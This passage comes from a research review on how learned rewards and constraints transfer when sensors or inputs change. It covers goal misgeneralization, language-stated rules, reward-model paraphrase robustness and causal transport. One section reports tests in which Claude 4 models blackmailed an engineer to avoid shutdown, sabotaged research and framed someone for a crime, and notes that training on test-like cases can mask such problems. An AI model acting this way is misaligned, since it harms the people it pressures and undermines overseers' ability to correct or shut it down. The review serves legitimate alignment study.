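An example with invented numbers shows how a reward can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose the true reward is minus the distance to the target, and the network learns this plus 0.1 times the speed at which the arm spins. In the training data, distances differ by several units and speeds by at most 2, so the extra term shifts a comparison by at most 0.2 and rarely changes which trajectory ranks higher. But a policy trained on the learned reward can reach speeds that never appeared in the data. Spinning at a speed of 100 adds 10 to its reward, while moving to a target 5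 units away adds only 5.

Tien and colleagues' reaching robot did much the same. Speed and reward were slightly correlated in the data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Removing the irrelevant inputs, including joint angles and speeds, drastically improved its performance. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help the feeding robot, because its proxy was a relevant variable in the wrong form. Nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reduce the signed difference between the spoon and the mouth instead of the distance. The signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

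Missing inputs caused a different error in another feeding test, where the network could not observe the food on the spoon. The resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded in 4 per cent of runs. A policy with the same limited inputs but the true reward succeeded in 99 per cent. The inputs were therefore enough for doing the task but not for learning the reward. Similarly, a sensor change that removes a variable could prevent the algorithm from learning a constraint even if the robot can still do its task.

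### Training where goal and proxy disagree

Since a few well-chosen training levels can prevent the failure, it would help to find them automatically. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) asked the language model GPT-4 Turbo how training might mislead the cheese-seeking mouse, based on recordings of its behaviour. In 80 per cent of queries, it identified that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. The researchers then ran the mouse in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, had the model compare pairs of routes, and fitted a reward to its preferences. They finished training the mouse on this reward, but in the original mazes.

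Test reward rose for seven of the ten sizes of the region where the cheese could appear. It did not rise at the smallest size, where the cheese was always in the corner, because a penalty for visiting the corner when the cheese is elsewhere never applies in such mazes. Later language models would probably compare routes better but could not have removed this limit.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) change the training levels. They call a level *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy earns a true reward more than a constant C below the maximum possible in that level. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Distinguishing levels make up a small share α of training and a larger share β of deployment.

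Conventional training maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of levels, and in practice it stops at a policy within some ε of the maximum. By the first theorem, if total reward lies between 0 and 1 and α is no larger than ε, such a policy can pursue the proxy perfectly in deployment and lose more than βC of true reward. This is because a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the rest, so its average loss in training is at most α. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible.

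The alternative is to minimise the worst-case *regret*, which is

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected true reward of a policy in level θ and the maximum is over all policies π′. An adversary chooses the levels on which the current policy has the most regret, and the policy trains on those. The second theorem states that any policy within ε of the best solution to this problem loses at most ε in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. The policy can observe which level it is in, so a single policy can be optimal in every level and have zero regret. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε even on the adversary's levels, and no deployment mix can be worse.

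If α and ε are both 0.01, C is 0.5 and every deployment level is distinguishing, the first theorem allows a loss of more than 0.5, while the second limits the loss to 0.01. The second guarantee weakens when the policy cannot observe the whole level. If a robot's sensor reports "obstacle" for both people and boxes, no policy can be optimal both in a level with a person and in an otherwise identical level with a box in the person's place.

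Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested training methods in three grid worlds, where a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in a corner, cheese that was usually on a dish, or chests to open with keys. Conventional training misgeneralized in the corner and key tasks until about 10 per cent of the training levels were distinguishing. In the dish task, 1 per cent was enough. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner task with 1 per cent, and some succeeded with less. The strongest version edits old levels to create new ones and calculates the best achievable reward exactly. It was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero that the team tried, down to one level in 100,000.

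Weaker versions failed when distinguishing levels were so rare that the adversary rarely or never found one. An adversary that could create such levels by editing avoided this failure, even when the original mix contained none. The method also did badly with keys and chests when it had to estimate the best achievable reward from the agent's own record. The agent rarely happened to do well in the distinguishing levels, so its estimated regret there was small. In this case the editing method did worse than conventional training.

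Better estimates of regret are therefore important. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) propose one that identifies challenging levels better than earlier estimates. Their full method has its clearest advantage in large environments. They aimed to improve performance on unseen levels in general, so a test against proxy goals would be a natural next step.

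### Proxies in an inferred constraint

An inferred constraint is more vulnerable to proxies than the goals in these mazes were. The maze agents received the correct reward throughout training, but a constraint-inference algorithm has to learn the prohibition itself, as Tien and colleagues' networks had to learn the reward. Training then steers the policy toward reward wherever the learned cost is low. If the quickest route passes close to a visitor without a vest, a robot that learned the rule about orange will take it.

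Direct evidence is scarce. In a grid world from *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava, and both the goal and the lava stayed in place throughout training. The agent's policy, a readable decision tree, worked for that layout but evidently did not capture the general task. The test levels move both the goal and the lava, so an agent could fail there because it learned the wrong goal or the wrong prohibition.

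Minimax-regret training does not carry over directly to constraints either, because it assumes a reliable reward signal in distinguishing levels. For the warehouse robot, such a level would contain a person without a vest. A simulator could generate that level, but the learned rule forbids only orange, so it would assign no penalty there. Regret calculated from that rule would be zero, and nothing would lead the adversary to choose the level. Somebody would have to demonstrate or label the correct behaviour. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several functions that fit the training data and deferring to people where they disagree, which could show where a demonstration or label is needed. They warn that requiring all the functions to agree may make a system too conservative.

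### Sensors that remove, separate or add a proxy

One example of a proxy that disappears comes from the video game Pong, where the opponent's paddle constantly follows the ball, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that agents had learned to position their own paddle by watching the opponent's. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, a standard agent failed even to catch the ball. The opponent was still playing and the ball was still visible, so only the description of the game had changed. Another version hides nothing but changes the dynamics. The opponent stops moving after it returns the ball, so its height is no longer a good guide to the ball's.

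Describing the state as a list of objects does not solve the problem by itself. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) took agents that receive such lists and tested them on 15 altered Atari games. Colour changes hardly affected the agents, but most gameplay changes caused large drops in performance. Human players did better on most of the altered games, which suggests the games had not become harder. As *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) points out, a list of objects still contains both the paddle and the ball, so the correlation between them remains. Delfosse and colleagues corrected their agent by deleting the opponent's position from its distance calculations, which requires knowing what to delete. Methods that search for the causal variables try to avoid needing that knowledge.

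The invisible opponent made the Pong agent lose, which is easy to notice. A constraint that loses its proxy can fail without hurting task performance. Suppose the warehouse replaces its colour camera, and engineers train a new policy on the new readings but keep the rule about orange. The new policy performs the task as well as the old one, but the rule still depends on a colour that the readings no longer include.

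| New sensor | Readings for people and orange things | Effect of the old rule |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal camera | Shows warm bodies but no colours | Never applies if software treats missing colour as "not orange" |
| Camera that reports only warm or cool colours | Merges orange with brown | Also blocks cardboard boxes if "warm" counts as orange |
| Colour camera with a person detector | Reports people and orange separately | Protects workers in vests but not visitors |

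The person detector gives the robot the information it needs, but the old rule doesn't use it. Training the constraint further on new recordings would not help if everyone in them still wore a vest. Brown and Young's results suggest that a network that already relies on orange might then learn little about the new "person" variable, though they studied maze agents, not constraints. Recordings of an expert avoiding people without vests would separate the two features.

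Extra inputs can also introduce a new proxy. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. The same network drives well with the dashboard masked, because it has to attend to pedestrians. The paper also cites a driving simulation in which adding the car's past positions improved predictions on held-out data but made the driving worse. The average number of collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5, with wide variation between runs. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes such confusion as a continuing hazard. Its examples include robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint. Moving the camera would disturb that cue even if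 the robot and its task stayed the same.

A new sensor can sometimes fix the problem by accident. Suppose engineers run the colour and thermal cameras side by side for a month and use the old rule to label the thermal readings. If everyone who comes near that month wears an orange vest and nothing else is orange, the forbidden readings are exactly those with a person nearby. Thermal readings don't record colour, so the new classifier may learn to recognise warm bodies, and it would then protect visitors without vests too. But if such visitors came during that month, the old rule would label their thermal images as permitted, and the new classifier would learn that some people are safe to approach.

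## Do constraints stated in language carry over better?

The rule about orange failed because the algorithm had stored a colour as a proxy for a person. An engineer could instead write "keep away from people", which mentions no colour, camera or detector. Similarly, "do not touch the hot pan" could be given unchanged to a robot with a thermometer and a robot with a camera. Stating a constraint in language therefore seems to let it survive any change of state representation.

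The usual reply is that the sentence forbids nothing until "hot", "pan" and "touch" are connected to measurements. This step is called *grounding*, and it has to be redone for each new representation. With a thermal camera, "hot" could mean a reading above 50 °C. With an ordinary camera, it might have to mean that the burner under the pan is lit, which misses a pan that someone has just taken off the heat. If hot and cold pans give identical readings, the translation condition fails, and rewording the sentence can't fix it. The sentence also leaves out details that a measured constraint specifies, such as how hot is too hot.

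A function M maps a sentence x, which states the constraint, to a cost function C. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) applies this mapping to language models, where states and actions are texts and a constraint might be "Do not reveal private data". If the state representation changes, x stays the same but the inputs to C change, so at least part of M has to change too.

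In most of the robot studies below, people who already knew the constraint wrote the sentence stating it, which avoids the problem of inferring a constraint from behaviour without solving it. Someone inferring the constraint from the warehouse recordings could just as easily write "keep away from orange", and every later robot would then follow the wrong rule.

### Learning to interpret written rules

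In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (2020), Yang, Hu and colleagues built a benchmark for agents that must obey written rules. They paid online workers to write the rules in their own words and collected 984 sentences for a grid world and 2,381 for a simulated robot. Some rules limit how often the agent may enter a type of square, and others set a minimum distance from an object. A third type takes effect only after some event, as in "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass."

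Their agent has two networks. The *interpreter* takes in the sentence and the agent's view of the 7-by-7 grid of squares around it. It outputs the number of violations the sentence allows and a mask that marks the forbidden squares in view. The policy network uses these outputs and the view to choose a move. To train the interpreter, the researchers let an agent move at random in a simulator that recorded every violation.

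The researchers then tested the agent on new maps with sentences it had never seen. They also changed the reward. For example, picking up a key had added 3 points in training and now subtracted 3. The policy trained further on the new reward, but the interpreter stayed fixed and the agent received no signal when it broke a rule. The agent still collected more reward with fewer violations than agents that processed the sentence and the view together in one network. It could also obey several rules at once if the researchers added the rules' masks together, although it had trained with one rule at a time.

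These results show transfer to new rewards and new wordings, but the underlying rules and the observation format stayed the same. In the grid world, the interpreter had learned how lava appears in one 7-by-7 view, so a different view would require new training with recorded violations. The robot version separates language from sensing more cleanly. Its interpreter only has to identify which of five kinds of object the sentence forbids, and that answer would still be correct after a change of sensor. The policy network, however, would have to relearn how each kind of object appears in the sensor readings.

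### Comparing a rule with a description

Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, avoid the need for recorded violations by comparing two texts. The language model GPT-3.5 first condenses the constraint to its essential meaning. A separate program uses fixed templates to describe what the agent is doing. A smaller language model then turns each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The predicted cost is

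ĉ = 1 if cos(h_c, h_o) > T, and 0 otherwise,

where h_c and h_o are the embeddings of the constraint and the description. The cosine measures how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction, and T is a threshold.

Agents trained on these predicted costs learned safe policies in a grid world and in simulated robot navigation, as did agents trained on the true costs. In some tasks, the agents trained on predicted costs broke the rules less often. Lou and colleagues suggest that the predictions sometimes flagged risky but permitted moves, which would make the agents overly cautious.

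The wording of the constraint caused many of the errors. On a map with a single safe path through lava, agents averaged 3.2 violations per episode with the condensing step and 6.8 without it, while earning similar rewards. Training the embedding model on pairs of constraints, labelled by whether both forbade the same thing, raised the share of violations it caught from 86.6 to 98.0 per cent. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly whether each description broke the rule, it missed few violations, but the agents trained on its answers earned less reward.

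This design could make it fairly easy to change sensors. Only the program that writes the descriptions depends on the sensor, so engineers could replace just that program. Lou and colleagues did not test this, and the threshold T might not carry over. They set T to 0.4 in the grid world and 0.55 for the robot, so a similarity of 0.5 would count as a violation in one and not in the other. New descriptions could need a new threshold, and checking it would require examples of violations.

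### Turning commands into formulas

Text similarity is a crude test for a rule such as "avoid First Street until you have been to the bank". *Linear temporal logic* (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, can state such rules exactly. F means "at some point", G means "always" and U means "until". The formula G ¬a, where ¬ means "not", means the robot must never be at a.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments*, describe a system called Lang2LTL that keeps the formula separate from the grounding. Suppose the command is to go to the store on Main Street, but only after visiting the bank. Lang2LTL processes it as follows:

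1. GPT-4 picks out the phrases that refer to places, "the store on Main Street" and "the bank".
2. The system compares the embedding of each phrase with those of the landmarks in a database and chooses the closest match, such as a particular supermarket.
3. It replaces the phrases with letters, which gives "Go to A, but only after visiting B". A language model trained for the purpose translates this into F(A) ∧ (¬A U B), where ∧ means "and".
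4. It puts the landmarks back in place of the letters and passes the formula to a planner.

The model that writes formulas never receives the name of a street or shop, so it can work in a new city without retraining. The next table gives the accuracy of the first two steps and of the whole system on commands about 21 cities. It also gives the whole system's accuracy on two sets of commands that other researchers collected.

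| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Finding the phrases that refer to places | 98.0% |
| Matching phrases to landmarks | 98.2% |
| Whole system, 21 new cities | 81.8% |
| Whole system, another team's outdoor commands | 49.4% |
| Whole system, another team's indoor commands | 78.3% |

If the errors are independent, the first two steps together succeed about 96 per cent of the time. The translation into a formula must then be right about 85 per cent of the time to give the overall accuracy of 81.8 per cent. Most errors therefore came from the translation step. Accuracy also fell on types of formula missing from the training data.

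The same weakness appeared on a real four-legged robot in two indoor spaces. Lang2LTL handled 52 of the 58 commands listed in the paper. Twelve of the 52 were impossible, such as going to a counter while never visiting it, and the planner correctly did not start. All six failures, including "visit counter at least six times", came from the translation step. A rival system, in which a language model writes code for the robot, produced acceptable behaviour for only 23 of the 52.

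A wrong formula is especially worrying for a prohibition. If the translation drops G ¬a ("never a"), the robot still reaches its destination, but the planner's guarantees no longer cover the ban. Grounding errors can also weaken a prohibition. When two branches of a coffee chain match a phrase equally well, Lang2LTL picks one at random, so a robot told to avoid the chain might avoid only one branch.

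The high score for matching landmarks is weak evidence that the system would work with new sensors. The 98.2 per cent measures how well the system matches phrases to database entries, not how well a robot recognises a landmark from its readings. Each entry contains a description of a landmark and a function that takes the robot's state and returns whether the robot is there. This function connects the landmark to measurements, and Liu and colleagues assume that engineers supply it along with a labelled map. If the robot switched from satellite positioning to a camera, the formula could stay the same, but the engineers would have to write a new function for every landmark.

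### Choosing features with a language model

Language can also help choose the state representation. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), a person describes a task and a language model selects the objects and colours relevant to that task. A robot then learns the task from demonstrations in which only those objects are visible.

*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024), which extends the method to users' preferences, describes the steps as a chain of functions. A captioner C turns the state s into a list of features in words, φ = C(s). The language model keeps the relevant subset, φ̂, and an inverse captioner turns φ̂ into a simplified state, ŝ = C⁻¹(φ̂). For the robots, ŝ is an image in which relevant objects have the value one and everything else is zero.

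One of the simulated tasks was to sweep a block without touching a pan. The language model has to keep both objects in the simplified image, because a policy that sees only the block can't avoid the pan. The image gives both objects the same value, so the policy must learn from the demonstrations, rather than from language, which one to sweep and which to avoid.

The method still worked well when irrelevant details changed. The researchers trained policies on objects in some colours and tested them on objects in others, or added distracting objects to the scene. With 50 demonstrations, the policies using simplified images outperformed a standard imitation method strengthened with added noise. In a study with 18 people, choosing features with the language model's help took much less time than choosing them by hand.

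In the simulator, however, the software supplied the outline and name of every object, so the first grounding step could not go wrong. A real robot had to find and name the objects in its camera images. It usually succeeded at bringing fruit and throwing away drinks, but most of its failures were captioning errors, in which the software detected an object but described it badly. Lang2LTL showed the opposite pattern, with reliable grounding and unreliable formulas, at least partly because a database supplied information that a robot would otherwise have to get through perception.

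A captioning error could be dangerous if it omits an obstacle, because the obstacle then disappears from the simplified image and the policy behaves as if the way were clear. Peng and colleagues also tested a version that keeps the original image alongside the simplified one, which would give the policy some chance of noticing the obstacle. They caution that features such as relative position are harder to express in words, and many safety rules concern distance.

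### Reward models and paraphrases

A language model receives a description of a situation as text, so paraphrasing it resembles changing the state representation. A rule about the meaning should give the same answer for both wordings. Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a network that has learned from human judgements to score answers. Any prohibition the reward model contains is an inferred constraint, because it comes from feedback on examples.

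*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such scores survive rewording. Each test item contains a question, a better answer and a worse one. The researchers altered the items in 28 ways that preserve the meaning or at least the ranking, and checked whether the reward model still preferred the better answer. One alteration turned "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" into "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea". Others added spaces around punctuation or introduced typos.

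Ten leading reward models all lost accuracy, and on some alterations they did worse than chance. The classifier with the highest original score lost its lead on 18 of the 28 alterations. In the mathematics items, every correct answer had originally appeared in a box and every wrong one under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95 per cent to 73 per cent. The model had evidently relied partly on the format, a proxy unrelated to the mathematics.

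Wu and colleagues also trained a more consistent reward model. For a question x, an answer y with human score s, and a paraphrase ỹ of the answer, training minimises

(RM(x, y) − s)² + α(RM(x, y) − RM(x, ỹ))².

The first term keeps the model's score close to the human score. The second penalises any difference between the model's scores for an answer and its paraphrase, and α sets the size of this penalty. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when the researchers paraphrased the test items.

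| Type of item | Standard model | Consistent model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Difficult chat | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Safety | 11.8 | 3.9 |
| Reasoning | 4.9 | 5.5 |

Safety judgements were the most sensitive to paraphrase and improved the most. The researchers trained on paraphrases alone because nobody can list every way an input might change, but the training also helped with other kinds of alteration. On ordinary chat, the average loss from these fell from 15.9 points to 8.3. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) tests a causal training method on the same benchmark.

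A consistent model can still be inaccurate, however, because it may give the same wrong answer to every paraphrase. On the original safety items, the consistent model scored 78.9 per cent and the standard one 84.6 per cent. After paraphrasing, the consistent model was ahead by only about two points. The training data contained no examples specifically about safety, which may explain the consistent model's lower score on the original items.

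### Training in English, testing in other languages

A change of language alters the input far more than a paraphrase does. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained several language models on 24,576 English pairs, each made up of a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same opening. They then gave the models openings that tended to provoke toxic text, in 17 languages, and generated 25 continuations of each. The table gives the share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation, averaged over the languages.

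| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23, 8 billion | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models probably improved less because the researchers adjusted under 2 per cent of their parameters. Training also made the text somewhat less fluent and, in several models, less varied.

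The researchers examined mGPT to learn why training in one language worked in others. Using English examples, they identified 36 of its 196,608 neurons (single units in the network) that contributed to toxic text. The same neurons responded to toxic openings in many languages and made toxic words in several languages more likely. Training reduced their activity across all 17 languages. The researchers also turned these neurons down directly in the original model, without this training, and average toxicity fell from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1.

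These neurons play the same role as the coordinates shared by Anwar and colleagues' robots. The network has already mapped words from different languages to a common internal feature, and training attaches the prohibition to that feature. If this explanation is right, transfer should be weaker where the mapping is poor. Li and colleagues tested this by measuring how well mGPT's internal representations could match sentences in other languages with their English translations. Toxicity fell more in languages with better matches, with a correlation of 0.73. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech showed the smallest improvements, and mGPT had seen less text in these languages than in the others.

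The result does not extend to every kind of safety training. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training a model in English to refuse malicious requests carried over poorly, even to a widely used language such as Chinese. Avoiding toxic words may transfer more easily than judging what a request is for. The test also relied on an automatic toxicity scorer that covers only fairly widely used languages, and it did not examine culture-specific insults.

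### Written principles and the move from chat to tools

Developers also write rules for language models in plain prose. In December 2024, OpenAI researchers led by Melody Guan introduced *deliberative alignment*, which teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. They reported that this improved behaviour on unfamiliar kinds of input, including formats outside the training data. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes remaining unsafe behaviour to the base model, the network before this training, and uses this finding to make answers safer as the model produces them.

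*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes at length the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models. A person can read and correct such a document, but a constraint stored in a neural network is hard to read or correct. The model still has to learn from training how the text applies to a given situation, so a written rule can also fail to transfer.

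One such failure occurred when models began to use tools. Nearly all of the Claude 4 models' safety training consisted of conversations, which had been enough for models that mostly chatted. But Claude 4 sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests where it could act through software. In one, it blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that gaps in the safety training were largely responsible, and that the model had reverted to behaving like the AI characters in the texts it first learned from.

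They tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The table gives sizes in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Additional training | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the tests, with ethical reasoning as well | About 30 million | 3% |
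| The same, with more cases | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The training in the last row consisted only of conversations in which the user faced the dilemma. The model still behaved better when it faced a dilemma itself and had tools to act with, and it also did best on a separate, broader assessment of its behaviour. Training directly on cases like the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not in other automated audits, so such training can hide a problem without fixing it.

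The quality of the answers affected the results for both principles and cases, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either. Training on cases like the tests worked well once the answers explained the model's values. In the final step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Leaving out that step raised misbehaviour to 19 per cent, almost as high as with no additional training. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles and showing good behaviour work best together.

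Small changes of format also had an effect. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to training conversations where the tools were of no use, misbehaviour in the tests fell substantially. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Changing the name is close to a pure recoding, since the situation and the available actions stay the same. Part of the model's good behaviour apparently depended on the name.

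Written principles can also affect what a model infers from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a statement of intended values before giving them examples of good behaviour. Models given identical examples could adopt different values if the earlier documents differed. The constraint inferred from the warehouse aisles similarly depended on the description, but with midtraining, developers can use the documents to steer the model towards the intended rule.

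A good test score still does not guarantee transfer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on cases like the tests and reached a blackmail rate near zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models.

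## Do constraints tied to causal variables carry over better?

A constraint takes effect through some measured variable, whether it is stored as a sentence or as a network. In the rule about orange, that variable was unrelated to why a collision is harmful. Many researchers therefore propose tying rewards and constraints to the variables that cause the harm, because they expect a cause to keep its effect at a new site even if the things that usually accompany it change.

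### Causal models

A causal model lists some variables and gives each one a function that computes its value from its direct causes and random influences. Researchers call such a function a *mechanism*. A small model of a warehouse floor could have three:

- wet = f(spills)
- sign = g(wet, staff habits)
- slick = h(wet, floor surface)

Suppose 20 of the 100 aisles are wet. Staff have put yellow signs in 19 of the wet aisles (95 per cent) and in none of the dry ones. One in ten wet floors is slick enough to make a robot skid, and no dry floor is. So 10 per cent of the aisles with signs are slick.

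An *intervention*, written do(sign = yes), replaces the mechanism for the sign with a fixed value and leaves the other mechanisms alone. If somebody put a sign in every aisle, the floors would stay as they were, and only 2 per cent of the signed aisles would be slick:

P(slick | sign = yes) = 0.10, but P(slick | do(sign = yes)) = 0.02.

Mopping every floor dry would bring the figure to zero. Wetness therefore causes slickness, and the sign does not.

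### Avoiding signs or avoiding water

Suppose an expert who looks closely at the floor never enters a wet aisle. The recordings show where the signs are and include readings from a moisture sensor, which detects 18 of the 20 wet floors and gives no false alarms. An unconstrained robot would use every aisle equally often, so a ban on signed aisles rules out 19 per cent of its trips and a ban on wet readings rules out 18 per cent. Scobee and Sastry's greedy method selects the ban on signs. It then stops, because adding the other ban would hardly improve the match.

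A second warehouse also has 20 wet aisles out of 100, but its staff have put signs in only 10 of those 20 and have left old signs in 8 dry aisles.

| Rule | Wet aisles permitted, first site | Wet aisles permitted, second site | Dry aisles blocked, second site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid signs | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| Avoid wet readings | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 | None |

The sign is the better guide at the first site, so more recordings from there would not reveal the problem. Only the mechanism g differs between the sites. The share of signed aisles that are wet falls from 100 to 56 per cent, while the share of wet floors that are slick stays at 10 per cent.

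The advantage of the rule about water depends on what changes. If the second site had a non-slip floor, the mechanism h would change and the rule about water would be stricter than necessary. If the new moisture sensor detected fewer than half of the wet floors, the rule about signs would be safer.

### Transporting a causal conclusion

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when a causal finding from one population holds in another. They imagine a medical trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average, but if people of the same age respond alike in both cities, researchers can reweight the results:

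P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z), summed over z,

where x is the treatment, y the outcome and z the age, and the asterisk marks New York. In the warehouse, x is crossing an aisle, y is a skid and z is wetness. If 40 per cent of the floors at a third site are wet, 4 per cent of crossings chosen at random will end in a skid.

The formula holds only if, once z is known, the outcome y does not depend on anything that differs between the two places. To check this, Pearl and Bareinboim draw the causal diagram and add a *selection node* pointing to every variable whose mechanism might differ. They then delete the arrows into x and test whether x and z together block every path from the selection nodes to y.

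The only selection node between the first two warehouses points to the sign, so wetness passes the test and the sign fails. At the first site, 1 of the 81 unsigned aisles is wet, and crossing an unsigned aisle leads to a skid about 0.12 per cent of the time. At the second site, 10 of the 82 are wet, which makes the risk about ten times as high.

Pearl and Bareinboim give a similar example in which researchers record language skill as a proxy for age. The average effect in Los Angeles applies unchanged to New York if New Yorkers merely acquire the skill younger, but it needs adjusting if they are older. When nobody has recorded age, the same data fit both explanations, so the analyst must know from another source which mechanism differs. They acknowledge that this takes more knowledge than drawing the diagram for one place. They also assume that both places share one diagram, and therefore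 the same variables.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must know to cope with many changes. They consider mixtures of *local interventions*, which alter a variable regardless of the others' values, as when staff wet a floor or remove a sign. The agent knows which change has occurred but gets no further training. If it always chooses the best policy, then in almost all environments its choices determine the full causal model of the variables that influence its utility. If it falls slightly short of the best policy, its choices determine an approximate model, with errors roughly proportional to the shortfall.

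The proof uses the point where the agent's choice switches. Suppose crossing an aisle earns 1 on a firm floor and −19 on a slick one, while a detour earns nothing. Staff wet each floor with probability p and dry it otherwise, and a wet floor is slick with probability q. Crossing is worth 1 − 20pq on average. An optimal agent that can't see the floor crosses when p is below 1/(20q). If it switches to the detour at p = 0.5, an observer can deduce that q is 0.1.

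The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment. This excludes most robot control, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend beyond this case. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar theorem for agents that can pursue many goals. It also shows that an optimal agent that considers only immediate results does not need to learn how its actions change the world.

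Richens and Everitt's theorem covers only some changes of representation. The changes the agent must handle include losing some of its inputs, so the theorem applies to a broken sensor. It does not cover a change in the set of environment variables, which Richens and Everitt say is not naturally described as an intervention.

The theorem also assumes that the utility function is known, but an algorithm that infers constraints has to find part of that function. A robot could have a perfect causal model of wet floors and still infer that it must avoid signs rather than wet floors.

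### Finding the causes of an expert's actions

Research on causal confusion in imitation learning began with a similar mistake, in which a network learned to brake when a dashboard light was on. De Haan and colleagues proposed a remedy that assumes some unknown subset of the state variables influences the expert. They train a single network with randomly chosen variables hidden, so that it learns a policy for each of the 2ⁿ possible subsets of n variables. To find the right subset, the method can either run the policies and favour variables associated with a high total reward, or ask the expert what to do in states where the policies choose different actions.

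They tested it on two control tasks and three Atari games, after adding the previous action to the inputs, which made ordinary imitation worse. In the control tasks, tens of trial runs were enough to identify the right variables and recover most of the lost performance. GAIL, the imitation method that Anwar and colleagues adapted, needed about 1,500 runs to do as well on one of these tasks. Trial runs also helped in the Atari games, but asking the expert did not.

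Trial runs would not work for an inferred constraint, because the reward they measure does not include the prohibition. A robot that took shortcuts through wet aisles would score higher. Asking the experts could work, but it would reveal what they relied on, which may not be what causes the harm. If they had avoided wet floors by looking for signs, asking them would correctly show that the signs influenced them.

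One of de Haan and colleagues' experiments directly tests a change of representation. In a task where a car must climb a hill, they rotated the three-number state by a fixed random angle. The method did worse, even though the rotation loses no information.

| Way of finding the causes | Score, original variables | Score, rotated variables |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trial runs | −137 | −145 |
| 20 questions to the expert | −140 | −165 |

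The method can only keep or drop whole variables, and each rotated variable mixes causes with irrelevant information. The same would happen if the warehouse software coded wetness and sign as 0 or 1 and reported their sum and difference. Both numbers are needed to tell reliably whether the floor is wet, but keeping both also keeps the information about the sign.

Later researchers found other forms of causal confusion. For example, a driving policy that receives the car's speed can learn that a stopped car should stay stopped. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, each form has needed its own fix or laborious queries to an expert during training, and nobody has shown that a fix for one form works for another. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) also treats reward misidentification from preferences as causal confusion.

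### Rewards that fit every group of experts

If experts differ in irrelevant ways, comparing them can expose a proxy. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, treat the differences between experts as the result of interventions and look for a reward that fits every group. Ordinary IRL pools all the demonstrations, so the largest group can dominate. Their method adds a penalty for each group e,

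‖E_e[φ] − E_model[φ]‖²,

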